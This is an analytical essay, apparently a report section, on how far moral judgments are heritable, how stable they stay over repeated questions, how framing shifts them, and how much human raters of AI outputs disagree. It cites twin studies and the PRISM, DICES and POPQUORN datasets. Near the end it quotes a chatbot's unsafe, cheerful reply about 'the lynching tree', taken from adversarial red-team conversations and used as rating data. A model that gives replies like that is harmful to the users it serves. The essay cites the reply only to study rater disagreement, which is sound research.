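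Finally, the simple formulas assume that genetic effects are additive, so that each gene variant contributes a fixed amount whatever other variants a person has. But combinations of variants may also matter, and identical twins share whole combinations while fraternal twins often do not. In the German data, benevolence correlated at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.17 in same-sex fraternal twins. From these correlations, the formulas give 66% for genes and −16% for shared environment. A negative variance is impossible, so either the additive assumption is wrong or the correlations are off by chance. Kandler and colleagues estimated the genetic share at 40%, using a model that allowed for combinations and included the parents' answers.

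Even with better models, culture can be hard to distinguish from genes. According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a critical essay, cultural transmission from parents can follow the same pattern as genetic transmission. Researchers then need special assumptions, or data on adopted or fostered children, to separate the two. Genes may also have an effect through how other people treat a child. A child with an obedient temperament may receive more praise for obedience and come to value it more, and the twin model would count at least part of this as genetic.

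### The dispute over moral foundations

Moral foundations theory traces people's moral concerns to innate intuitions. Smith, Alford and colleagues tested this in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017). They reasoned that if the theory is right, people's moral foundation scores should be fairly stable and partly heritable, and changes in them should predict changes in political attitudes. They used data from Australian twins who answered questions in about 2008 and again in about 2010. The twins' scores changed substantially, and the study found little evidence that the scores were heritable or that the changes accounted for changes in political attitudes.

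Jonathan Haidt reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal in 2014 and published that review in *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016). He argued that the first survey had barely measured the foundations. It had only two questions per foundation, and his own team had left three of the ten questions out of the standard questionnaire because they lowered its reliability or did not improve it.

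To show how much this mattered, Haidt compared scales of different lengths, using answers from 28,596 people who had taken a longer questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, estimates a scale's reliability from how strongly its questions correlate with one another.

| Scale | Average internal consistency | Average correlation with political ideology (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|
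| Six questions per foundation | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Four questions per foundation | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| The two questions per foundation from the first twin survey | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Smith and colleagues defended the two-question scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-question scales, but the longer scales included the same two questions. Haidt repeated the calculation with columns of random numbers and got 0.74. If all four questions were unrelated, the two-question scale would still be expected to correlate at about 0.71 with the four-question scale, so a correlation of 0.73 is hardly evidence of a good measure.

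He also objected to the format of the ten questions, which all asked how relevant a consideration was to the twins' moral thinking. Some people rate nearly everything as relevant. In a nationally representative American sample, the relevance questions had an internal consistency of 0.89 even though they covered five supposedly different concerns. Two such questions can therefore correlate well without measuring the same foundation.

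Measurement error lowers a heritability estimate, which on average equals the true heritability multiplied by the scale's reliability. Suppose genes account for 40% of the variance in people's actual concerns and shared environment for 10%. On a scale with a reliability of 0.53, the estimated heritability would be about 21%. With 500 identical and 500 fraternal twin pairs, the 95% interval from the simple formula would run from about −2% to 45%, so researchers could easily fail to detect a real genetic influence.

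Haidt's strongest criticism is about stability. The second survey used four questions per foundation instead of two, so a twin's score may have changed because the questionnaire did. Testing stability properly requires asking the same good questions both times. Haidt also rejected the prediction that changes in moral concerns should produce changes in politics. He argued that political affiliation is a social identity, and that a person who visits a poor country may become more compassionate without changing party.

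Even given his criticism, the second survey is a partial test of heritability. It used the 20-question version, the shortest that his team endorses, although he considered the measurement poor in both surveys. Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, later reanalysed the data in ways meant to raise the heritability estimate. They ignored the distinctions between the five foundations and the differences between the sexes, and they dropped questions on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. The genetic share still came to only 12–14% for the 10-question version and 23–24% for the 20-question version. Models without genetic influence fitted the data equally well.

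The longer version gave a higher estimate, as expected if short scales understate heritability. A model without genes fits equally well, but this shows only that the data can't distinguish a modest genetic influence from none. The Australian questionnaire data are therefore weak evidence against heritability, though they don't support high heritability either.

Smith and Hatemi also gave twins moral dilemmas of the kind common in research on dual-process theory, which explains verdicts as a competition between quick emotional reactions and slower reasoning. Unlike relevance questions, which require people to describe themselves, the dilemmas required a verdict on a case. They found "consistent and significant evidence of heritability" with this measure. Whether moral judgment appears heritable therefore seems to depend partly on the questions.

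Zakharin and Bates (2022) re-examined moral foundations in two independent twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They assumed that a few broad factors underlie the five foundation scores and estimated how heritable those factors are.

| Factor | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Individualizing (care and fairness) | 49% |
| Binding (loyalty, authority and purity) | 66% |
| General moral concern | 40% |

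These figures conflict less than they seem to with the much lower ones from Smith and Hatemi. A broad factor contains only what several scores share, so it excludes much of the measurement error in each score. If the binding factor accounted for half of the variance in authority scores, a heritability of 66% for the factor would contribute only 33 percentage points to the heritability of those scores.

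The theory also predicts that each foundation has its own genetic influences. Zakharin and Bates found only partial support for this, and their article is inconsistent about how much. The abstract lists specific genetic influences on care, fairness and purity, but the discussion describes three of the five effects as non-significant, which would leave only two. Zakharin and Bates suggest that people may learn the distinction between loyalty and authority entirely from experience, but they consider it equally plausible that their samples were too small and their shortened questionnaires too crude to detect the missing effects.

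The broad factors also depend on how researchers model the questionnaire. An earlier paper, *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021), found that existing models of the questionnaire's structure fitted people's answers poorly. The general factor is especially hard to interpret because it may partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings, which could also be partly heritable.

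### Utilitarian attitudes and moral development

Willingness to sacrifice one person in a dilemma is a narrow measure of utilitarian thinking. Smith and Hatemi cite a 2015 study by Kahane and colleagues that found this willingness had little relationship to other utilitarian beliefs. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures two attitudes separately. Impartial beneficence is a commitment to increasing everyone's well-being without favouring any person or group. Instrumental harm is a willingness to hurt or coerce people for a greater good.

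Timothy Bates used this scale with 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports heritabilities of 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm and 52% for utilitarian inclination overall. Shared environment had minimal influence. The genetic influences on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were largely separate, so a person with an inherited tendency towards impartial concern is not necessarily more willing to harm someone for the greater good.

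The difference between 58% and 42% may be due to chance. With samples of this size, estimates from the simple twin formula have a 95% margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points either way, depending on whether the sample sizes count pairs or individuals. A model that leaves out shared environment would have a narrower margin, but only by assuming that the home has no influence.

An earlier study, *A Behavioral Genetic Study of the Dark Triad of Personality and Moral Development*, found genetic influence on lower levels of moral development but none on the highest levels. The sample included 154 identical pairs and only 82 fraternal pairs. For a trait with moderate twin correlations, the margin of error on a simple heritability estimate would be about 50 percentage points either way, so it would be risky to conclude that advanced moral reasoning has no genetic component.

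### Twin studies of values

More twin studies have looked at values. In *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published ones. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and shared environment generally had a weaker influence than genes. This range probably overstates typical heritability, because it omits the estimates that were not significant, which tend to be low.

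The German study of twins and their parents shows how much estimates can vary between values in the same sample. The last three columns in the table give estimates corrected for measurement error.

| Value | Genetic share, uncorrected | Genetic share, corrected | Environment shared by twins, corrected | Non-shared environment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 47% | 62% | 0% | 38% |
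| Benevolence | 40% | 55% | 1% | 41% |
| Self-direction | 39% | 62% | 1% | 31% |
| Conformity | 27% | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| Security | 0% | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| Average of all eight values | 26% | 37% | 11% | 50% |

Some rows add up to less than 100% because a small part of the variance comes from a correlation between parents' genes and the homes they provide. On average, the correction lowers the non-shared part from 65% to 50%. The non-shared part is still the largest, so it is not just noise.

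### What small shared-environment estimates say about upbringing

If shared environment accounts for little of the variance, growing up in the same home does little to make siblings' answers more alike, apart from the effect of their genes. This is surprising in children aged 7 to 11 who still live with their parents. The German estimates imply that the parent–child correlation for self-direction would be about 0.20 if it passed from parent to child only through genes. The observed correlations between mothers or fathers and their sons or daughters were 0.13 to 0.23, which leaves little for parental example to explain.

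Twin studies measure only what makes people differ. Teaching children to be kind may be very effective and still explain almost no variance if nearly all parents do it. Kandler and colleagues found that parents and children both rated benevolence as highly important and power as least important, and they suggest that upbringing may shape this shared ranking.

Parents can also make their children less alike. One twin may adopt a strict father's rules while the other rebels, and the model then counts the father's influence as non-shared environment. If strictness affects only children with a certain genetic temperament, identical twins will react alike more often than fraternal twins, and the model will count much of the effect as genetic.

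A small share also doesn't mean that every home has a small effect. As with countries, a 10% share can still produce a visible gap, because the expected scores for homes one standard deviation above and below average would be 0.63 standard deviations apart. Estimates of zero may also be misleading, because shared environment makes fraternal twins more alike relative to identical twins, while combinations of genes make them less alike, and the two effects can cancel out. The model that Kandler and colleagues used can't estimate both at once from data on twins and their parents.

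The influence of shared environment also varies by trait. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* describes it as usually modest in adults but notes exceptions. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* reports one such exception, using combined data on twins and their relatives from several age groups. Parents' environmental influence contributed significantly to family resemblance in authoritarianism but was negligible for social dominance orientation. Parental example may therefore matter more for some attitudes than the German results for basic values suggest.

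### Why heritability is not another predictor

The heritability of moral judgments can overlap with the variance explained by politics and personality, because genes can affect moral judgments through a person's politics or temperament. Suppose conservatism explains 15% of the variance in authority scores and is 40% heritable. Then 6 of those 15 percentage points are associated with genetic differences. If authority scores are also 40% heritable, adding 40% and 15% could count some of the same variance twice. A twin model and a regression on conservatism divide the same total variance in different ways, as a company can divide its sales by region or by product.

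Researchers can test for a genetic overlap between politics and moral judgment by correlating one twin's politics with the other twin's moral answers. If the correlation is higher in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genetic differences probably affect both. Researchers still would not know whether politics changes moral views, moral views change politics, or the genes affect each separately.

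Heritability within a country also doesn't show what causes differences between countries. If every Australian's purity score rose by one point, the twin correlations and the heritability would stay the same. Purity scores could therefore be 50% heritable in both Ireland and Egypt even if religion and law caused the whole gap between their averages. Similarly, Australians' acceptance of divorce has risen far too quickly since the 1980s for genetic change to explain, however heritable opinions about divorce were at any given time.

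Heritability can change when the environment does. If genetic differences contribute 40 units of variance and environmental differences 60, heritability is 40%. If schooling and media became more uniform and halved the environmental variance, heritability would rise to 40/70, or 57%, even though the population's genes were the same. Most of the moral twin studies above used Australian samples, so their estimates may not hold for people who grow up under very different institutions.

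An AI designer cannot use a heritability estimate to learn anything about a particular user. Twin researchers compare pairs of relatives without identifying particular genes, so even a company that had its users' DNA would not know from these studies which genes to look for. An identical twin's answers would be more useful, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would explain only 25% (0.5²) of the variance in a user's own answers. A user's previous moral judgments already reflect whatever her genes and upbringing have contributed, and a model can learn from those judgments without knowing how much each contributed.

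## Studies that repeat questions and cross judges with cases

A user's earlier moral judgments help a model predict her later ones only if she would give the same answers again. A survey that asks each question once can't show whether she would. Suppose someone rates cheating on taxes as worse than assault. She may have believed this for twenty years, or she may have read the scale backwards. If her country, religion and politics don't predict the answer, it adds to the unexplained variance in both cases.

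Researchers can learn more by having every participant judge every case (a crossed design) and then judge the same cases again later.

### Crossing judges with cases

A crossed design shows whether people disagree in general or only about particular cases. Suppose Anna rates how much moral concern a pig deserves at 8 and a tree at 4, while Ben gives the pig 4 and the tree 8. Anna and Ben both average 6, and so do the pig and the tree, so all the variance comes from the interaction between judge and target. A survey that asked only about pigs would make Anna look more compassionate than Ben.

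Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, applied this approach to the moral circle, the set of beings that a person considers worthy of moral concern. They analysed ratings of many targets by 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Differences between targets, differences between judges, and the interaction between the two each explained a substantial share of the variance, and the interaction explained as much as either of the other two.

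This limits what general facts about a person can explain. If empathetic people show more concern for every target, empathy can explain some of the variance between judges but none of the interaction. Political orientation could explain some of the interaction if, for example, conservatives were relatively more concerned about their compatriots and liberals about wild animals. A developer who knows how people usually rank the targets and how generous a particular user is overall still can't predict which targets that user ranks unusually high or low.

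An earlier version of the article, *A variance component analysis of the moral circle*, reported few differences between the four countries. But all four are wealthy and Western, so this is little evidence about how Indonesians or Nigerians would differ. The results also depend on the choice of targets, since a list that runs from humans to insects will produce more variance between targets than a list of mammals.

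The results may not hold for judgments of wrongness either. Two people can agree that a pig deserves moderate concern but disagree about whether it is wrong to eat one. As Malle warned, researchers can't safely generalize from one kind of moral judgment to another.

Criminal sentences are closer to verdicts on acts. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, 2021) describes a study in which judges chose sentences for the same short case descriptions. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average for the same crime. If the sentences for each crime follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3.1 years.

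Kahneman calls all of this disagreement "noise", including the part that comes from judges' settled opinions. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* explains that some judges are harsher overall, that the same judge varies from day to day, and that judges disagree about which cases deserve the most severe sentences. In many settings, this disagreement about particular cases is the largest source of noise. It corresponds to the person-by-case interaction in the opening section. In that section, "noise" meant only a person's inconsistency with herself.

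The broader meaning makes sense in court, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge she gets. It is less suitable for moral questions in general.

### Separating opinion from noise

A second round of ratings allows an analyst to separate the interaction from noise. Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable view and some random noise. Subtracting a person's second answer from her first removes the stable view and leaves only the difference between the two noise terms. Since the noise terms are independent, their variances add up, so

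noise variance = ½ × average squared difference between a person's two answers to the same case

In the imaginary study in the opening section, the interaction and the noise had a combined variance of 37. The average squared difference between a person's two answers would be 40. The noise variance is half of that, or 20, and the interaction accounts for the other 17.

Any noise left in an interaction component makes it look larger than it is. This matters for a comparison like Jaeger and Wilks's, because the noise affects the target and judge components much less.

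### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They judged the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize. After another week, 241 completed a third round.

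| Act that would save five people | Correlation, rounds 1 and 2 | Crossed the midpoint | Correlation, rounds 2 and 3 | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luring a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% | 0.68 | 17% |
| Diverting poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 20% | 0.65 | 16% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 10% | 0.85 | 7% |
| Killing a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 8% | 0.69 | 6% |
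| Killing a fellow hostage at a guard's request | 0.66 | 16% | 0.74 | 15% |
| Smothering a baby whose crying would attract soldiers | 0.74 | 12% | 0.77 | 10% |
| Average | 0.66 | 14% | 0.74 | 12% |

About half of the ratings changed between the first two rounds, and 14% crossed the midpoint. Those that crossed moved by an average of 3.56 points. The smallest possible crossing is two points, from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 3, so many of these changes were more than wavering around the middle of the scale.

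Few people changed sides on whether the surgeon should kill the patient, yet the correlation for that dilemma was fairly low, probably because nearly everyone thinks the surgeon should not. When people hardly disagree, even a little noise makes up a large share of the variance. A model could predict most answers without knowing anything about the user, but it would struggle to identify the few people who dissent.

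The instability was spread widely across participants. Between the first two rounds, 46% of people did not cross the midpoint of the scale on any of the six dilemmas, 33% crossed it on one and 21% crossed it on more than one. If everyone had been equally likely to cross it on any given dilemma, the expected figures would be about 41%, 40% and 19%. A developer could not remove much of this inconsistency by discarding the answers of a few unreliable people.

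Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had already excluded people who failed an attention check, 67 of 461 in the first round and 68 of 356 in the second. But an attention check can't detect someone who reads a story carefully without taking it seriously. Uhl, a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, has a similar worry about research on sentencing, and doubts that busy judges pay much attention to hypothetical cases. If they don't, researchers may mistake inattention for genuine inconsistency.

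In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that judgments about killing dilemmas were similarly stable to judgments about items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and from another questionnaire, which treats morality as a form of cooperation. We might have expected the dilemma judgments to be less stable, because the dilemmas are designed to be hard.

An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong present as the same result. But Helzer and colleagues correlated people's average answers to five yes-or-no dilemmas. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the correlation for single answers in that study was presumably below 0.66.

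### The reliability ceiling

If the noise in two answers is independent, only the stable view makes them correlate, so the retest correlation equals the reliability, the stable share of the variance. Like a twin correlation, it does not need squaring. Since a stable trait can't predict random noise,

R² for a single answer = reliability × R² for the stable view

Stable traits can explain at most all of the variance in people's stable views, so with a reliability of 0.66, they can together explain at most 66% of the variance in single answers. A predictor that explains 10% of the variance in single answers explains 0.10/0.66, or about 15%, of the variance in stable views. For the gas dilemma, which has a reliability of 0.55, it would explain about 18%.

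A person's previous answer correlates at 0.66 with her next one, so it explains 0.66², or 44%, of the variance. This is below the 66% ceiling because the previous answer also contains noise. The average of two previous answers would explain about 52%. To approach 66%, a model would need many answers from her to the same question.

The ceiling also applies to questionnaire scores. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies of the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which authority scores had retest correlations of 0.71 and 0.59. In the non-American samples described earlier, political position explained 15% of the variance in authority scores. If those scores were about as reliable, politics would explain 21% to 25% of the stable variance. So noise reduces the share of variance that politics appears to explain, but it can't be the main reason politics leaves most disagreement about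 authority unexplained.

The 66% figure depends on the sample and the method. A more diverse sample would probably have more stable disagreement and therefore a higher ceiling. The calculation also treats a genuine change of mind as noise, which would make the ceiling too low, while people who remember and repeat their earlier answers would make it too high. In the last two rounds the correlation rose to 0.74, which may be because participants had settled on their views or because they remembered their earlier answers. A temporary state such as tiredness might explain part of the remaining 34%.

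### Whether people had reasons to change

People may change an answer because they have reflected on it or discussed it, or they may change it at random. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether their participants had changed their answers for reasons, and found little sign that they had.

If reflection causes people to change their answers, those who think more carefully or are more willing to revise their beliefs should change theirs more often. But a measure of open-minded thinking did not predict who changed. Enjoyment of difficult thinking and scores on a set of trick maths problems were only weakly related to crossing the midpoint, in opposite directions, and the enjoyment scale was unreliable.

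Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their minds. They accounted for 17% of all the rating changes between the first two rounds and 19% of the midpoint crossings, so their ratings hardly changed more than anyone else's. Perhaps reflection had little effect, or perhaps people are poor at noticing what changed their minds.

People also didn't seem to grow more confident. When ratings changed but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, the new rating was more extreme only 45% of the time.

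Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also argued that a change made for reasons should last. They found that people whose ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale between the first and second rounds had 4.9 times the odds of crossing it again between the second and third. They concluded that changes did not generally persist.

The odds ratio is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Together with the overall crossing rates of 14% and 12%, it implies that roughly a third of those who had crossed the midpoint crossed back, compared with about 9% of everyone else. So about two thirds of those who had crossed did not cross back, although some may have moved to "neither".

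We can compare this with what pure noise would produce. If someone's answers vary randomly around a fixed view, every order of the same answers is equally likely. The sequence yes, no, yes is as likely as no, yes, yes, and no, yes, no is as likely as yes, no, no. People whose first two answers differ should therefore return to their original side half the time, or slightly less often if some choose "neither".

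A return rate of a third is lower than that, which suggests that some of the changes lasted. The estimate is rough because the published odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between participants and between dilemmas. Even the lasting changes may not have come from reasoning, since people may have repeated their most recent answer to be consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a better test, in which people are given arguments against their judgments between rounds. Comparing them with people who received no arguments would show how much of the change was due to reasons.

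### Choosing who gets a kidney

Researchers have also repeated questions about a decision that AI systems might help make. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average.

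That project had fewer than 50 participants in each study. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of imaginary patients, who differed on eight features such as number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life the transplant would add. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

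On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight features, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided.

A rate of 20% is high for a choice between two options. Someone who tossed a coin every time would, by chance, give one answer more often than the other, and would depart from that "usual" answer only about 34% of the time over six answers and 38% over ten. The 20% average could also hide large differences between people, with some never changing their answer and others close to guessing.

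Keswani and colleagues found that people were less consistent when they had difficulty choosing between two patients, when they considered more features, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. They inferred that the instability was not just random noise, but noise alone could produce the result for difficulty. They measured difficulty by giving each patient a score based on the features that mattered to the participant. As in the YouGov story experiment, the difference between two patients' scores is the log odds of choosing one over the other.

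Under this model, a person whose priorities never change still picks the lower-scoring patient with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference between the two patients' scores. A gap of 2.75 gives 6%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 20%. People with fixed values could therefore produce the whole observed range, because they find it harder to choose between patients with similar claims.

Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change in how people weighed the features. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often that person's models agreed. The models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, which constant noise would not explain. But the correlation between agreement and time was only −0.12, so the drift was slight for most people.

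People with unstable judgments were harder to predict. The researchers trained models on each person's own answers and compared 153 people whose repeated answers and session models were both unstable with 147 people for whom both were stable. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The difference was 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group.

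Some of this extra error is unavoidable. The best possible model of a person with fixed views predicts her usual answer to each question. If she gives a different answer 20% of the time, no amount of training data about her will bring the error rate below 20%. For people who were unstable in both respects, some of the error was also avoidable. In three of four tests, models trained on a single session became less accurate as the participants answered more questions, so newer data might have helped.

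### Deciding which answer counts

The more stable participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, because concentrating on one or two features takes less effort. It could also be learning, since people may discover what matters to them by making choices. A developer should give more weight to the early answers if the cause was fatigue and to the later ones if it was learning, but the choices alone don't show which it was.

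People's answers can change between sessions even when their opinions don't. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims to a kidney, but has to choose one, may not always pick the same patient. If she could answer that the claims are equal, she might do so in every session. The Moral Machine had a similar problem when it required users to choose between men and women.

Developers therefore need more than repeated choices. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for the reasons behind their decisions and pointing out inconsistencies to those who keep changing their answers. A participant who sees her two conflicting answers might say that she misread a number, changed her mind, or finds the case too close to call. People often explain their own judgments inaccurately, but her explanation still adds information that her choices don't contain.

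Philosophers face the same difficulty when they test moral theories against judgments about cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If nothing favours one over the other, we have less reason to trust either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test whether philosophers' judgments are more stable than those of people in an online survey, but they cite studies in which morally irrelevant influences affected philosophers' judgments too.

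### Framing effects

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same case differently because of how it is described, for example by the lives a policy saves or by the lives lost under it. Researchers usually measure these effects by giving each version to a different group. This can show that framing matters on average, but it leaves the number of people affected very uncertain.

Suppose 60% of one group approve of a policy with the first wording and 50% of another group approve of it with the second. Perhaps only 10% of people would answer differently depending on the wording. But the same figures would arise if 50% approved only with the first wording, 40% only with the second, and 10% with both. In that case, the wording would change the answers of 90% of people.

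In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) made this criticism of earlier research and tested four types of framing by showing the same people different versions. They concluded that their results strengthened the evidence that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Such a test also needs a baseline, because people change their answers even when the wording stays the same. If 20% of people crossed the midpoint after the wording changed, and 14% would have crossed it anyway, the new wording would have raised the rate by only six percentage points.

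Framing also affects how we should interpret the reliability ceiling. When researchers repeat a question with the same wording, and the wording sways a person the same way each time, that person's answers look more stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest study also showed each participant the dilemmas in the same order in the first two rounds, so a consistent effect of order would not have lowered the correlation. Keswani and colleagues varied the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left, so some of the changes they recorded could be reactions to the layout.

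Suppose 66 of 100 units of variance are stable when a question is repeated in the same words, but 10 of those 66 come from people's individual reactions to the wording. Only 56 would then carry over to a differently worded version. A model that had learned a user's answers from a questionnaire would therefore predict her judgments less well when she raised the same issue in her own words.

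## Disagreement among the people who rate AI outputs

Most of the people whose ratings shape a chatbot compare several answers to the same question, or decide whether a conversation is unsafe or a post offensive, rather than judge trolley problems. Researchers can divide the variance in these ratings into the same components as the variance in moral judgments.

### How researchers collect the ratings

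Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots. Participants first described themselves in a survey and were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they rated highest.

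Because participants wrote their own messages, few of them judged the same thing. If a Brazilian gives lower scores than a Dane, she may be stricter, or she may have asked harder questions. Groups did ask about different things. Older people, for example, discussed elections and travel more than younger people did.

Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, partly solves this problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India repeatedly chose the best of four answers, making 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts.

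People who rate the safety of AI outputs usually judge one reply at a time. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, DICES-350, 123 Americans judged the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of the 104 whose work seemed reliable. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers recorded that rater's verdict as unsafe.

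### How ratings differ from moral judgments

A rater who prefers one answer about euthanasia to another may agree with its moral position or may find it clearer. In PRISM, longer answers and answers with numbered lists scored higher and refusals scored lower, but these and similar features explained only 6% of the variance in scores. Participants also disagreed about how much values should matter. Nearly everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

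Raters can find an output offensive or unsafe without judging it morally wrong. For example, someone can be offended by a joke but think it was fine to tell it, and a rater in DICES could mark a reply as unsafe because it promoted a brand. A preference between two answers is closest to a moral judgment when the answers take different moral positions and are otherwise alike.

### Disagreement between posts and about a post

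Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed judgments of whether English and Spanish tweets were related to sexism. Six people labelled each tweet. The researchers' model treats a yes-or-no label as the result of an underlying score, which depends on the tweet, its language, the rater and the rater's demographic characteristics. Models of this kind fix the residual variance at π²/3, or 3.29, so we can calculate each component's share:

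| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Rater | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

Differences between tweets account for about 79% of the variance in Mohammadi and colleagues' results, not the 92% they report, which is the sum of the first three rows of their table. The remaining 8% is the residual, but in the abstract they mistakenly attribute it to demographic factors. The demographic effects are in a separate part of the model and are not included in this total.

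Even the corrected 79% doesn't measure how much people disagree about a given tweet. The tweet component is large because nearly everyone agrees that certain tweets are sexist and others are harmless. For a single tweet, only the rater and residual components remain, with a combined variance of 8.83. Differences in how readily raters call tweets sexist in general account for 63% of that variance, and the other 37% combines raters' reactions to the particular tweet with noise.

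These estimates are rough, partly because Mohammadi and colleagues gave extra weight to labels from rare demographic groups, which can distort variance components. But raters clearly often disagreed about individual tweets. The majority of men and the majority of women agreed on only 74% of tweets, although gender had no significant effect on how readily people called tweets sexist. With only six raters per tweet, individual differences can easily change either majority.

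Some demographic effects were large but hard to use for prediction. Other things being equal, Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters of calling a tweet sexist, and raters in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of raters in Europe. Together, these effects give a Black rater in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a White rater in Europe. A model that adjusted for this rater's race but not region would raise its prediction when it should lower it.

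### Demographic effects on offensiveness ratings

The POPQUORN dataset provides an early example of demographic effects that are statistically significant but small. Pei and Jurgens (2023, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*) had 262 Americans rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, with each person rating 50. On average, Black raters rated the same comment 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did, and people aged 60–64 rated it 0.31 points more offensive than those aged 18–25. Men and women did not differ significantly.

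The significance of these results is doubtful because the analysis had no separate baseline for each rater. It treated 50 ratings from one strict person almost as if they came from 50 different people. Suppose general strictness accounts for a fifth of the variance among ratings of the same comment. The standard errors for demographic effects should then be larger by a factor of

√(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 3.3

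With standard errors that large, none of the demographic differences in the model would be significant.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the same ratings with a baseline for each rater. No demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but hateful words in a comment raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

Maurer and colleagues also reanalysed D3CODE, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity by people in many countries. After filtering, it had 4,309 raters and about 32 ratings for each of 4,402 comments. They randomly split the raters in half and fitted the same kind of model to each half. The model pushes weak effects towards zero, and they counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

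How much people cared about protecting others from harm, measured as the care foundation, was the only rater characteristic that survived by itself in both halves. This is plausible, since a question about care is closer to a judgment of toxicity than a question about age or country is. But surviving shows only that an effect is probably not zero, and the model may have suppressed other small, real effects. Both halves also rated the same comments, so the result might not hold for other comments.

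About 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between a rater's characteristics and particular kinds of offensive word. Women, for instance, may react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution. A model that learned only that women are slightly stricter or more lenient than men on average would miss such effects. However, only about half of all the surviving effects were stable enough to appear in both halves when the raters were split in two.

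### Who considers a chatbot's reply unsafe

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed DICES ratings from 252 people in the United States and India. In one example, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% among White raters.

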